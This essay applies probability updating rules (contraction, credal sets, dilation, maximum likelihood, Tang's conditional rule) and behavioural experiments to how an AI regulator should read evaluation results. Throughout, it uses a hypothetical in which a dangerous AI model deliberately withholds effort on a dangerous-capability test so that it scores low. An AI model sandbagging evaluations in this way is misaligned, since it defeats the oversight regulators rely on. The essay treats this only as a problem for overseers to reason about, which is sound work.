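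### Mixing one's own view with a recommendation

Sometimes the regulator receives only a verdict, such as "acceptable for release", with no pass rates and no account of the method. Ke, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *Learning from a black box*, propose a simpler rule for this case. The decision-maker translates the recommendation into a single belief that fits it, then takes a weighted average of that belief and the prior:

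posterior = *w* × prior + (1 − *w*) × recommended belief

Both *w* and the recommended belief may differ between recommendations, but neither depends on the prior. Ke and colleagues call this the contraction rule because it moves every prior closer to the recommended belief.

If the regulator takes "acceptable" to mean a 5% probability of danger and gives its own prior of 20% a weight of 0.7, its estimate falls to 15.5%. This calculation requires no likelihoods, only the assumption that whoever made the recommendation meant well. That assumption is hard to make about a developer, but it might be reasonable for an outside laboratory.

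Noor and Yang's formula can also be written as a weighted average, but its weight depends on how surprising the result is, and the regulator averages two posteriors that both incorporate the prior. The contraction rule fixes the weight and the recommended belief in advance, which causes several problems.

A regulator that initially put the risk at 2% would raise its estimate to 2.9% on hearing that the system was acceptable, even though the recommendation agrees with its view.

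The order of recommendations also matters. Suppose "unacceptable" stands for a 70% probability of danger, again with a weight of 0.7 on the prior. A regulator that starts at 20% and hears "acceptable" and then "unacceptable" ends at 31.9%, which is too high even for limited release. If it hears them in the opposite order, it ends at 26.0% and can allow limited release. Under Bayes' rule, the order of two independent results makes no difference.

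In the working-paper version of their article, Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022) show that the effect of order can grow, rather than fade, as more alternating recommendations arrive. In the example, the gap between the two orders widens from 5.9 percentage points after one pair to 11.5 in the long run, and the estimate keeps moving between 31.8% and 43.2%. Two people who start at 50% and hear the same alternating recommendations can also end up permanently on opposite sides of 50%, even if they agree about what each recommendation means. This happens if each gives a weight above about 0.62 to the recommendation they favour and correspondingly less to the other.

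Ke and colleagues defend some of this behaviour. Under Bayes' rule, a person who hears an informative recommendation repeated endlessly approaches certainty, which seems rash when nobody knows how the recommender works. Under the contraction rule, the person's estimate approaches the recommended belief and stops there. They also prove that, with three or more possible states of the world, no updating rule can have both of two properties that seem desirable. The first is that if one person is more confident in an option than another, that person remains at least as confident as the other after both hear the same recommendation. The second is that someone who hears equally good sources recommend two options in turn eventually regards the options as equally good.

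A regulator can usually avoid choosing between such properties by asking how the evaluator reached its verdict. Even rough pass rates would let the regulator use Noor and Yang's formula, in which the order of two independent results doesn't matter. The contraction rule is more useful as a description of how people respond to advice they don't understand.

### How people respond to an unexplained AI recommendation

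Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested the rule in an experiment. (DGP stands for data-generating process, the way a source arrives at its message.) They recruited 377 US residents online and showed each 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw a message from an "AI Assistant" saying "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then change their answer. More accurate answers increased the chance of a $6 bonus. Excluding rounds that ran out of time left 60,252 pairs of answers.

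About half the participants received no information about the AI. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time overall, 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. The AI was considerably more accurate than the participants, whose first answers fell on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases. After they saw the AI's recommendation, that share rose only to 66.2%.

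Participants left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time. When they changed it, how far they moved depended heavily on their initial answer. The middle columns of this table give the average changes towards the recommendation, and the last column gives the change that Bayes' rule would require after a recommendation of "Over 21" if the AI's errors were independent of the participant's own.

| First answer (probability of being over 21) | Change after "Over 21" | Change after "Under 21" | Bayes' rule after "Over 21" |
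|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 29 points | close to 0 | about 4 points |
| Near 50%, on the side the AI contradicted | 8 points | 8 points | about 24 points |
| 90% or more | 1 point | 20 points | about 2 points |

The Bayesian figures start from 2.5% (the average in the lowest group), 45% and 97.5%. Compared with these figures, people who were almost certain moved much too far when the AI contradicted them, and people who were unsure moved much too little.

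Limited trust can't explain this pattern by itself. Moving someone from 2.5% to the 31.8% that participants reached on average would take a likelihood ratio of about 18, which would also move someone from 45% to 94%. Participants may not have meant their extreme answers literally, though, since someone who enters 2% after four seconds may be less certain than that.

Kovach and colleagues compared three models by fitting them to 70% of the data and using them to predict the rest. The first was a version of Bayes' rule that allows people to overweight or underweight the prior or the recommendation. The second was the contraction rule. The third came from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), by Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid. Under this rule, a person finds the belief closest to their prior that is consistent with the recommendation, and moves part of the way there. For example,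 someone whose prior is 10% and who hears "Over 21" moves part of the way to 50%, while someone whose prior is 80% doesn't move.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Average squared error | Share of predictable variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Bayes' rule | 3 | 0.0402 | 42.0% |
| Contraction rule | 4 | 0.0336 | 90.9% |
| Inertial updating | 1 | 0.0336 | 91.4% |

The contraction rule fits well overall but is wrong at the extremes. With the fitted values, it predicts that someone above 85% will become less sure after hearing "Over 21", just as the regulator at 2% became more worried, but real participants hardly moved. The rule also cannot produce the many unchanged answers unless it predicts that nobody ever changes.

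Two of the experiment's three authors helped devise the inertial rule, though they had registered the prediction test in advance. The averages also don't show how much participants differed. The flexible Bayesian model predicted best for 37.7% of participants, a larger share than for either of the other two models.

Telling participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they updated, even though it gave them most of what they needed to apply Bayes' rule. Without that information, they guessed its overall accuracy fairly well, at 67% on average. Giving a regulator's staff an overall accuracy figure may therefore not stop them from dismissing a verdict when they are unsure and overreacting when it contradicts them. Requiring them to write down the two likelihoods and the trust weight before calculating a posterior would at least expose the error. But the participants were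 judging faces for small sums and had no reason to think the AI's answers were slanted, so the experiment can't show how officials treat a developer that wants a particular answer.

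## Updating when no single reading can be given a probability

To use Noor and Yang's formula, a regulator has to assign a probability that a result came from the test the developer describes, and sometimes it has no basis for doing so. It may know that a model could have withheld effort, and roughly how the scores would look if it had, but have no record of similar models from which to judge how likely it is that this one did.

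The regulator can avoid guessing by using a credal set, a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, repeat a comparison of such a set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The regulator's estimate is then a range from the lowest probability any member gives to the highest. The difficulty is updating the set when a result arrives. Theorists have proposed several rules, and given the same set and result, one rule can justify general release while another leaves the regulator unable to say whether even limited release is safe.

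### A score with two opposite readings

Suppose a test of a dangerous ability gives a score of "low" or "high". On the face-value reading, a low score is equivalent to a pass in the running example, so 30% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones score low. On the withheld-effort reading, dangerous systems hide their ability and safe ones don't, so a low score is equivalent to a fail in that example, and 70% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones score low. The regulator is sure of its 20% prior but can't say how likely either reading is.

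| | Danger after a low score | Danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Face-value reading | 7.7% | 63.6% |
| Withheld-effort reading | 63.6% | 7.7% |
| Equal probability for both | 20% | 20% |

The credal set contains both readings and every mixture of them. If the regulator applies Bayes' rule to each member, a prior of exactly 20% becomes a range from 7.7% to 63.6%, whatever the score is. Statisticians call this dilation. The bottom of the range would justify general release, and the top would rule out even limited release.

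A regulator that gives the two readings equal probability expects a low score from half of all dangerous systems and half of all safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so its estimate stays at 20% and it allows limited release.

The two regulators agree on the prior and on how the test would behave under each reading. They differ only over whether the face-value reading has a probability of exactly 50%. At 60%, a low score would reduce the probability of danger to 16.5%, but at 40%, the same score would raise it to 24.3%. General release after a low score requires the face-value reading to have a probability of at least 87%, and limited release requires at least 30%. The regulator with the credal set considers every value from 0 to 100%, so its analysis yields all of these results.

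The regulators also differ in what they learn about the test. Most systems are safe, and safe systems usually score low on the face-value reading, so a low score raises the second regulator's probability for that reading from 50% to 78%. The first regulator's set still includes every probability from 0 to 100%. Hibshman and Weninger call this problem belief inertia. In their example, an urn holds 100 red, yellow and blue balls in unknown proportions, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If each member of the credal set assumes a fixed mix of colours, then after any number of red draws the range of probabilities for the next draw is almost the same as at the start.

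The withheld-effort reading is extreme because, under it, safe systems display a dangerous ability nine times out of ten. In a more realistic version, every dangerous system holds back and scores low, while safe systems still score low 90% of the time. The probability that a system is dangerous then ranges from 7.7% to 21.7% after a low score, which permits limited release on either reading. After a high score, the range is 0% to 63.6%, since a system that holds back never scores high. As with elicitation of unknown quality, repeating the test only widens the range. After ten low scores in a row, the top of the range is 41.8%, because a safe system scores low all ten times only 35% of the time, while a system that holds back always does.

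Dilation occurs only if a score might point in either direction. If the regulator suspects at worst that the test is worthless, it knows which way to update but not how far. The range is 7.7% to 20% after a low score and 20% to 63.6% after a high one.

### Rules for updating the set

Full Bayesian updating keeps every member and applies Bayes' rule to each, however low a probability that member gave the result. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the members that gave the result the highest probability. On the face-value reading, 78% of all systems score low, compared with only 22% on the withheld-effort reading. After a low score, a regulator using maximum likelihood updating therefore keeps only the face-value reading and estimates the probability of danger at 7.7%.

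If the score is high, the withheld-effort reading predicted it better, by the same 78% to 22%. The regulator then keeps that reading, under which a high score is reassuring, and again arrives at 7.7%. It would therefore grant general release whatever the test showed.

Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes a family of rules between these extremes. The regulator shrinks its set part of the way towards the best-predicting members and then applies Bayes' rule to whatever remains. A number α from 0 to 1 measures how far it shrinks the set:

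new set = α × best-predicting members + (1 − α) × original set

In the example, α is the lowest probability the regulator still considers possible for the reading that predicts better. If α is 0.25, the regulator drops every mixture that gives this reading less than a 25% chance.

*A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information* (Tang 2020) offers a rule called conditional maximum likelihood, which produces a single number. For each state of the world, the regulator takes the highest probability that any reading assigns to the result, then puts those probabilities into Bayes' rule. The highest probability of a low score is 70% for a dangerous system (on the withheld-effort reading) and 90% for a safe one (on the face-value reading). The likelihood ratio is 7/9, which gives a 16.3% probability that the system is dangerous. The figures for a high score are the same.

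| Rule | Danger after either score |
|---|---|
| Full Bayesian (α = 0) | 7.7% to 63.6% |
| Relative maximum likelihood, α = 0.25 | 7.7% to 33.3% |
| Relative maximum likelihood, α = 0.5 | 7.7% to 20% |
| Relative maximum likelihood, α = 0.75 | 7.7% to 12.5% |
| Maximum likelihood (α = 1) | 7.7% |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 16.3% |

Tang designed the conditional rule for cases like this one, where the prior is precise and only the information is ambiguous. Under this rule, the order of independent results doesn't matter, and a precise prior never becomes a range. But the rule takes its two likelihoods from readings that can't both be true, and Tang shows that its answer may differ from what Bayes' rule would give for any member of the set.

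### Dilation, contraction and sure loss

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, define three strange ways a range of probabilities can change when it is updated. In dilation, every possible result gives a wider range that contains the original. In contraction, every possible result gives a narrower range inside the original. In sure loss, the whole range ends up above the original after every possible result, or below it after every possible result. None of these can happen to someone who assigns a single precise probability to everything, because that person's average posterior equals the prior.

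The maximum likelihood regulator suffers sure loss. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the system is dangerous. Before the test, the regulator values the ticket at $20 and would buy it for $19. After either score, it values the ticket at $7.70 and would sell it for $8. It therefore loses $11 whatever the score and whether or not the system is dangerous. The conditional rule also leads to a sure loss, though a smaller one, because it lowers the regulator's probability of danger from 20% to 16.3% after either score.

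Gong and Meng prove that full Bayesian updating never causes sure loss or contraction, but it gives ranges at least as wide as those of the two other rules they examine and is the most prone to dilation. A regulator that starts with a range of 0 to 100% for the probability of danger will also still have that range after any result that every probability distribution in its set gave a nonzero chance, so it can learn about the system only if it starts by ruling out some probabilities.

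Gong and Meng trace all three effects to a missing fact about how the information came about. They illustrate this with a puzzle in which three prisoners await execution and one of them, chosen at random, will be paroled. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully says "B". If C is to be paroled, the guard had to say "B". If A is to be paroled, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows which he would have preferred.

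A's chance of parole was 1/3 before the guard named B. It is now 1/2 if the guard would always have named B when free to choose, and 0 if he would always have named C. Full Bayesian updating gives the range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule, which in this puzzle is the same as maximum likelihood updating, gives 1/2, and it would also have given 1/2 if the guard had named C. Both answers can be right only if the guard would always name B when free to choose and would also always name C, which is impossible. The maximum likelihood regulator makes the same mistake when it assumes, after seeing a low score, that models don't hold back and, after seeing a high one, that they do.

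Full Bayesian updating can mislead in a similar way if the regulator combines the worst cases for different scores. The probability of danger could be 63.6% after a low score under one reading of the test, or 63.6% after a high score under another, but no single reading gives both results. If a low score is that alarming, a high score would have been reassuring. A regulator combines these incompatible readings if it concludes that the probability of danger may have tripled whatever the test shows.

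Choosing a rule therefore means assuming something about how the information came to be missing, and Gong and Meng want users to state that assumption openly. Their second puzzle shows how much the assumption can matter. A boxer and a wrestler are about to fight, and nobody knows anything about their chances. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that either the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails.

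Dempster's rule now gives the boxer exactly a 50% chance, and would have done the same if the witness had reported a mismatch, so this is a contraction. The 50% figure is right if the witness means that the coin decides the fight. If the witness merely saw both events and noticed that they matched, the report is no evidence of how good the boxer is, and full Bayesian updating leaves his chance anywhere from 0 to 100%. The witness uses the same words in both cases, but the other things the witness might have said are different, so a regulator needs to know what a report could have contained as well as what it does contain.

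### Is dilation a defect?

In Hibshman and Weninger's example, one coin is fair and another has an unknown bias. Before anyone tosses them, the chance that they will match is exactly 50%, whatever the bias. Once the fair coin lands heads, the chance of a match equals the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability has widened from a single number to the full range, even though seeing the fair coin land seems to reveal nothing about whether the other will match it. Either the original 50% was too precise or the new range is too vague.

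Hibshman and Weninger propose adding further levels of belief, with a credal set over the members of the first set, another over that one, and so on. At the second level, the range can still stretch from 0 to 100%, but far fewer members are near the extremes. They conjecture, with support from small simulations, that as the levels increase, almost all members converge on spreading their confidence evenly over the first set. If that is right, dilation effectively disappears at high levels. In the running example, an even spread over all mixtures of the two readings returns the estimate to 20%. A regulator who uses this method therefore ends up close to the equal-probability regulator's starting point, with a precise prior that Hibshman and Weninger regard as natural but that no evidence about AI systems supports.

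The defence of dilation is that the original 20% never depended on what the scores meant. On either reading, the two possible posteriors average out to the prior, so the regulator's ignorance about the test made no difference. Once a particular score arrives, that ignorance matters, and the range shows how much. The regulator still knows everything it knew about the system, but its estimate now depends on whether the model was holding back.

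A wide range also protects the regulator from manipulation that the narrower rules allow. Suppose a developer offers a test with ten possible results and leaves unclear which of ten scoring keys applies. Each key marks a different result as safe. Under every key, a safe system always gets the marked result, while a dangerous system gets each result 10% of the time. Without knowing the key, nobody can learn anything from the result. Yet a regulator using maximum likelihood updating assumes that the key is the one that marks the observed result as safe, and lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 2.4%. Conditional maximum likelihood also gives 2.4%, and both rules give this answer whichever result occurs. Full Bayesian updating gives a range from 2.4% to 100%, which shows that the test hasn't settled whether the system is dangerous.

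Tang proves that this weakness is general. When the receiver uses the conditional rule, a sender who can choose any ambiguous test can get as close as they like to their best possible outcome. But full Bayesian updating can be manipulated too, as with the doctor in Beauchêne and colleagues' drug example. Cheng shows that in another of their examples, their scheme does worse than the best clear test if the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood. The sender can fix this by giving each message the same probability under every reading, so that the receiver has no grounds for discarding any reading.

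According to Gong and Meng, how troubling dilation is depends on what the range is for. If the range estimates some true figure, we expect evidence to narrow it, so a range that is certain to widen defeats the purpose. If it represents the prices at which someone would bet, sure loss is intolerable, while dilation only means that the person declines more bets. Neither case exactly fits a regulator. It can't decline to decide, because refusing release is also a decision, and that decision does harm whenever the system is safe.

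A range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose prisoner A may exchange fates with C after hearing the guard's answer. A's chance of parole is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2, so exchanging can't lower A's chance, whatever the guard's habits. Similarly, the regulator facing the more realistic withheld-effort reading can allow limited release after one low score, because 21.7% is below its limit of 30%. In the original example, the range spans both limits. Reporting "20%" would then hide that the decision depends on an unanswered question, so the regulator should report the range and say which reading produces each end. The single figure is better only if the regulator has some evidence that the two readings are about equally likely.

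### What people do with ambiguous information

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2019), Shishkin and Ortoleva tested whether people's beliefs dilate. A computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. Subjects chose a colour and stated how much money they would accept instead of a $20 bet on it. In some rounds, they first saw a message about which colour the computer had drawn. Whether the message was true depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, and subjects were not told how many there were of each.

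If a subject thinks the message could be true with any probability from 20% to 80%, then after either message a bet on either colour could win with any probability in that range. The theory predicts that someone who judges by the worst case and is otherwise indifferent to risk would value the bet at $10 before the message and $4 after it, and so should pay to avoid the message. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same prediction, because every possible mix of chips makes each message equally likely.

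Most subjects didn't behave this way. Shishkin and Ortoleva classed subjects as averse to ambiguity if they valued a bet on the urn with known proportions above a bet on an urn with unknown proportions. Most of those who were averse or neutral didn't change their valuations at all after a message, and they typically put no value, positive or negative, on receiving it. The minority who liked ambiguity raised their valuations substantially, as the theory predicts for them.

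A study by Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) suggests the opposite. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) reports that subjects in the study saw an ambiguous message about one of two options and chose between them. The option the message concerned paid slightly more in every case, yet subjects preferred the other one. When also given the choice, they preferred not to see the message. People may therefore dislike ambiguous information when they can't easily ignore it.

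In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2019) tested whether people's estimates still balance when a signal is hard to interpret. An urn held ten balls and was equally likely to contain nine red and one black or one red and nine black. Subjects picked a colour to bet on and gave the known chance of winning that they found as attractive as the bet. The experimenters then described a second urn, made by adding equal numbers of red and black balls to those in the first. Subjects said how they would value their bet if a ball drawn from the second urn were red, and if it were black.

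For 68 subjects, the experimenters added five balls of each colour. Bayes' rule then gives a 66% chance of winning after a favourable draw and 34% after an unfavourable one. For the other 86, they added either 0 or 45 of each colour and gave no indication of how likely each number was. If they added none, the chance of winning is 82% after a favourable draw and 18% after an unfavourable one. If they added 45 of each, the chances are 53% and 47%.

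Bayesian reasoning requires subjects' two later values to average to their first, whatever they believed about the added balls. A person who always assumed the worst would use 53% and 18%, which average 36% instead of 50%. In the 2019 working paper, 47% of subjects with the clear signal came within 2.5 percentage points of the required average, compared with 31% of those with the ambiguous signal. Many answers were confused, since 42% of subjects with the ambiguous signal and 31% of those with the clear one moved in the wrong direction at least once. Epstein and Halevy therefore repeated the comparison without those subjects and a few who had answered inconsistently.

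| Remaining subjects | Clear signal (44 people) | Ambiguous signal (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Later values average out to the first | 64% | 40% |
| Average is too low (aversion to the ambiguity) | 14% | 27% |
| Average is too high (attraction to it) | 23% | 33% |

Ambiguity made people less Bayesian, but they deviated in both directions about equally. So a regulator can't assume that staff will err on the side of caution when a result is unclear.

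An experiment by Yucheng Liang compared sources of unknown accuracy with sources of known accuracy that were equally accurate on average. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that subjects reacted too little to the uncertain sources, particularly when the news was good. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is 50%, and a source that is right either 60% or 90% of the time predicts a win. A source known to be right 75% of the time would raise the chance to 75%, but Tang's conditional rule raises it only to 69%. The rule therefore predicts an under-reaction, though in this example it is just as large for bad news. A person who used full Bayesian updating and judged by the worst case would react too little to good news, putting the chance at 60% instead of 75%, but too much to bad news, putting it at 10% instead of 25%, which doesn't match what Liang found.

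Kellner and colleagues used messages that were partly clear, so subjects had a reason to pay attention. A computer drew a number from 0 to 100, and subjects earned more the closer their guess was. They saw one of three symbols before guessing. One meant that the number was below 50. Of the other two, one meant that it was between 50 and a known cutoff and the other that it was above the cutoff, but a ball drawn from an urn decided which symbol had which meaning. Some subjects knew the mix of colours in the urn and others didn't. Each subject made nine guesses, with cutoffs of 54, 64, 86 or 96.

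Someone who considers both meanings equally likely should guess 75. With a cutoff of 86, someone who wants to minimize the worst-case expected error should hedge by guessing 80, which gives an expected error of 13 under either meaning. Kellner and colleagues focused on subjects who had shown they could update correctly on clear messages. Ambiguous messages shifted these subjects' guesses significantly in the predicted direction. Among ambiguity-averse subjects, a significant part of the shift came from this kind of hedging, and an effect of similar size came from anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number. Ambiguity-neutral subjects also shifted their guesses, but apparently without hedging. Kellner and colleagues suggest that their results are consistent with Shishkin and Ortoleva's if people ignore ambiguous messages only when those messages have no value to begin with.

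These experiments give little support to any single rule as a description of how people update, and they can't show which rule a regulator should adopt. Subjects who kept valuing the bet at the same amount may have ignored the message, treated true and false messages as equally likely, or used Tang's rule, since all three give the same answer when the prior is 50%. With the regulator's prior of 20%, the first two leave the estimate at 20%, while Tang's rule lowers it to 16.3% whatever the score. That would expose the regulator to a sure loss even if every subject had used Tang's rule.

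The subjects were also in a different position from a regulator. Nobody with a stake in their decision had filled the bag of chips, and they weren't allowed to look inside it. A regulator can often investigate, for instance by asking an outside laboratory to train the model further on the task and see whether its score jumps. If the laboratory could establish whether the model had been holding back, the regulator could discard one reading and use the single figure from the other.

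## Whether beliefs can reverse without new information

If a laboratory shows that a model was holding back, a low score that looked reassuring becomes a sign of danger. The regulator can change its mind without being inconsistent, because it has learned something new. Changing its mind without new information is harder to defend.

### The argument against reversal

Three premises together rule out such a change:

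1. The regulator's beliefs form a single probability function, which gives one number to every claim, including claims about how the test works.
2. The function changes only by conditioning. When the regulator observes something, its new probability for a claim is the one it already gave that claim on the assumption that it would observe this.
3. The regulator has worked out everything that follows from its beliefs.

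Under these premises, the regulator's beliefs before a result arrives determine which way that result will move its estimate. In the running example, those beliefs imply that a pass would lower the probability of danger from 20% to 7.7%. After the regulator observes a pass, it assigns that result a probability of 1, so conditioning on it again changes nothing. The estimate stays at 7.7% until the regulator observes something else.

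Further observations may reverse the regulator's estimate, but it can't know in advance that they will, because the average of its possible future estimates must equal its current one.

Anyone who defends a reversal must therefore reject a premise or point to new information. Learning how a test was run is new information. Suppose a regulator receives a pass, lowers its estimate to 7.7%, and then learns that the developer made five attempts and failed the other four. The estimate rises to 99.5%. All three premises still hold, because the regulator now has four fails it didn't know about before.

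A regulator violates the third premise if it works out the developer's incentives only after interpreting the result. For example, it might be reassured by a perfect score, then realise a week later that companies with dangerous systems had the most reason to train on the test questions. If that effect is strong enough, the score should have raised its estimate of the danger from the start. The regulator is right to correct its unfinished calculation, but if it looks for hidden incentives only when it dislikes a result, its errors will all be in the same direction. It can avoid this by thinking about incentives before the result arrives, or by re-examining passes and fails alike.

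The second premise fails when a regulator counts its own earlier interpretation as evidence. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) modelled this mistake in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. The people in their model interpret each unclear signal using what they already believe, remember only the interpretation, and then update as if the signal had been clear, so their prior counts twice.

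Suppose a regulator receives a result that dangerous and safe systems are equally likely to produce. This result should not change its estimate, but the regulator records it as a pass if it thinks the system is probably safe and as a fail if it thinks the system is probably dangerous. The regulator also receives one clear fail.

| Order of results | After the first | After the second | Correct final estimate |
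|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear result, then clear fail | 7.7% | 36.8% | 63.6% |
| Clear fail, then unclear result | 63.6% | 92.5% | 63.6% |

The same unclear result lowers or raises the estimate depending on the order in which the results arrive. A regulator can prevent this by recording the result as unclear, along with its likelihood under each reading, and never replacing that record with a verdict.

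### How people respond to irrelevant details

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people keep their beliefs unchanged after an uninformative signal. At a laboratory in Siena, 379 participants saw ten signals about which of two possibilities was true. They gave a probability after each signal and earned more for accurate answers. Participants knew that each signal had a 45% chance of pointing to the true possibility, a 30% chance of pointing to the false one and a 25% chance of being neutral.

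Some participants read about thefts in a small town with two suspects, and their neutral signals were clues that mentioned neither suspect. Others read the same story, but in neutral rounds they saw a message that there was no new information. A third group saw balls drawn from an urn, with white balls as the neutral signals.

| | Story with neutral clues | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
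|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their estimate after a neutral signal | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of the change, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants best described as resetting to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

It seems odd that participants so often changed their estimates after a message telling them there was nothing new. This may be partly because they had to set a slider again for each answer, which makes it hard to repeat a figure exactly. The larger changes in the first group are harder to explain this way, because participants often moved to exactly 50%, even from estimates far from it.

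The resets also lasted. When an informative clue followed a reset, the first group's answers were on average 18.9 percentage points from what updating their old estimate would have given, and 3.8 points from what updating from 50% would have given. Someone who has seen three more clues against one suspect than against the other should be about 77% sure. After a reset to 50%, they would need another three clues against that suspect to return to 77%.

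The evidence on neutral signals is mixed. Albertazzi and colleagues mention an urn experiment by LaBella and Koehler (2004) in which people largely ignored neutral signals, and one by Kieren and Weber (2025) in which people raised or lowered their estimates depending on whether the signal felt like good or bad news. The Siena story was balanced between the suspects, so 50% was both the natural starting point and an even split. It is therefore unclear whether a regulator with a prior of 20% would reset to 50% or return to 20%.

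After a failed evaluation, the regulator should put the probability of danger at 63.6% and refuse release. If pages of accurate but irrelevant detail returned that estimate to 20%, the regulator would allow limited release, which would help the developer. Checking the facts would not expose the problem, because every statement would be true. In the experiment, the resets almost disappeared when a plain message replaced the irrelevant clues. This suggests that regulators could take the simple precaution of requiring developers to mark which parts of a report bear on its conclusion.

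### Deciding by the worst case

Participants who reset were making a mistake. But many theorists deliberately reject the first premise and represent beliefs by a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. A common decision rule is to calculate each action's highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then choose the action for which this loss is smallest.

The losses in this table are consistent with the regulator's limits of 10% for general release and 30% for limited release. The last column uses the original ambiguous test. For any score on that test, the probability of danger ranges from 7.7% to 63.6%.

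| Decision | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Expected cost with no report (20%) | Worst case after either score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 16 | 0 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| Limited release | 7 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Refusal | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

With no report, the regulator allows limited release. It refuses release after seeing a score, whether low or high. It could have foreseen this refusal before the test, so it abandons its first decision without learning anything that counts against that decision.

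The reversal also increases the regulator's average loss. Refusing whatever the score gives an average loss of 3.2 per system, while allowing limited release whatever the score gives 2.2. Neither figure depends on what the scores mean, because neither policy uses them. The regulator would therefore do better to ignore the test and allow limited release under every probability distribution in the credal set.

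A regulator that decides by the worst case can also appear to read one report in two opposite ways. Suppose the company wants to offer the model to new customers, and hospitals already use it from an earlier trial. Recalling it from the hospitals would cause a loss of 20 if it is safe and none if it is dangerous. Keeping it there under constant supervision would cause a loss of 15 in either case. The worst case for a recall is that the model is probably safe, so the regulator uses a 7.7% probability of danger. That gives a recall an expected loss of 18.5, which is more than 15, so the regulator leaves the model in the hospitals under supervision. The worst case for a new release is that the model is probably dangerous, so the regulator uses 63.6% and refuses the release.

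No single probability fits both decisions, because refusing the new release requires an estimate above 30% and preferring supervision to a recall requires one below 25%. But the regulator holds the same beliefs in both cases and is only scrutinizing a different action. If it published just the figure behind each decision, it would seem to have changed its mind, which is another reason to publish the whole range.

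### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that behaviour like this counts against the view that it is rational to avoid bets with unknown odds. People avoid such bets in an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, in which an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 others that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays $10.

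| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 |
| Red | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, and a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow. Suppose a person choosing between the last two bets will first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black is somewhere between 1/3 and 1, while the chance of red could be 0. A person who judges bets by their worst case then chooses black or yellow, despite having preferred red or yellow before hearing that the ball wasn't yellow.

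Someone who foresees this would rather not receive the information, because without it they can take a bet with a 2/3 chance of winning, and with it they expect to end up with a bet that guarantees only a 1/3 chance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this aversion to free information as irrational, along with the sensitivity to sunk costs that appears in other versions of the theory. They conclude that the original preferences are mistakes too. In their view, people have learned to be wary when someone can manipulate the odds, and they misapply that habit to an urn nobody is manipulating. This criticism has less force against an AI regulator, because a developer often can influence the odds.

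Siniscalchi (2009) replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that avoiding information reflects a sensible trade-off. Information is valuable even when the odds are unknown, but so is being able to stick to a plan. The person avoids hearing about the ball only because they can't commit to the bet on red or yellow. Both sides reject the naive alternative, in which a person doesn't foresee abandoning their plan. A regulator that orders the ambiguous test while intending to allow limited release is naive in this sense.

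Siniscalchi also argues that if a person still holds their preferences after thinking them over, critics who call those preferences absurd are only expressing their own taste. This defence suits a private person better than a public body. A developer could fairly ask why it was refused a licence over a report that, by the regulator's own earlier reckoning, didn't count against its system.

In *Rejoinder*, the critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) also concede that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. A regulator that can't justify a 50% probability for either reading of its test faces this problem, and pointing out the drawbacks of using a credal set doesn't give it the evidence it lacks.

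### Dynamic consistency against consequentialism

The urn example shows why a better updating rule can't remove the conflict. Once the person knows the ball isn't yellow, only black and red remain. The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow would have paid, so consequentialism requires the person to make the same choice between black and red in both pairs. Dynamic consistency requires them to make the choice they judged best beforehand, which was black in the first pair and red in the second, so no updating rule can satisfy both requirements.

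The problem can't arise for someone who uses a single probability function. Adding the chance of yellow to both bets leaves their order unchanged, so a person who prefers a bet on black to a bet on red must also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Siniscalchi explains that this principle, together with the updating rule Savage based on it, is equivalent to dynamic consistency and consequentialism combined. The preferences in Ellsberg's example violate the principle, so anyone who has them must sometimes give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

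The exception is a rectangular set of priors. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining one member's probabilities for the test results with the updated beliefs of any members, which can differ from result to result. A single prior in the set can then contain the worst case for every result, so the worst case before the test combines the worst cases after it, and the best advance plan matches the later decisions. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, adds that full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating give the same answer for a rectangular set.

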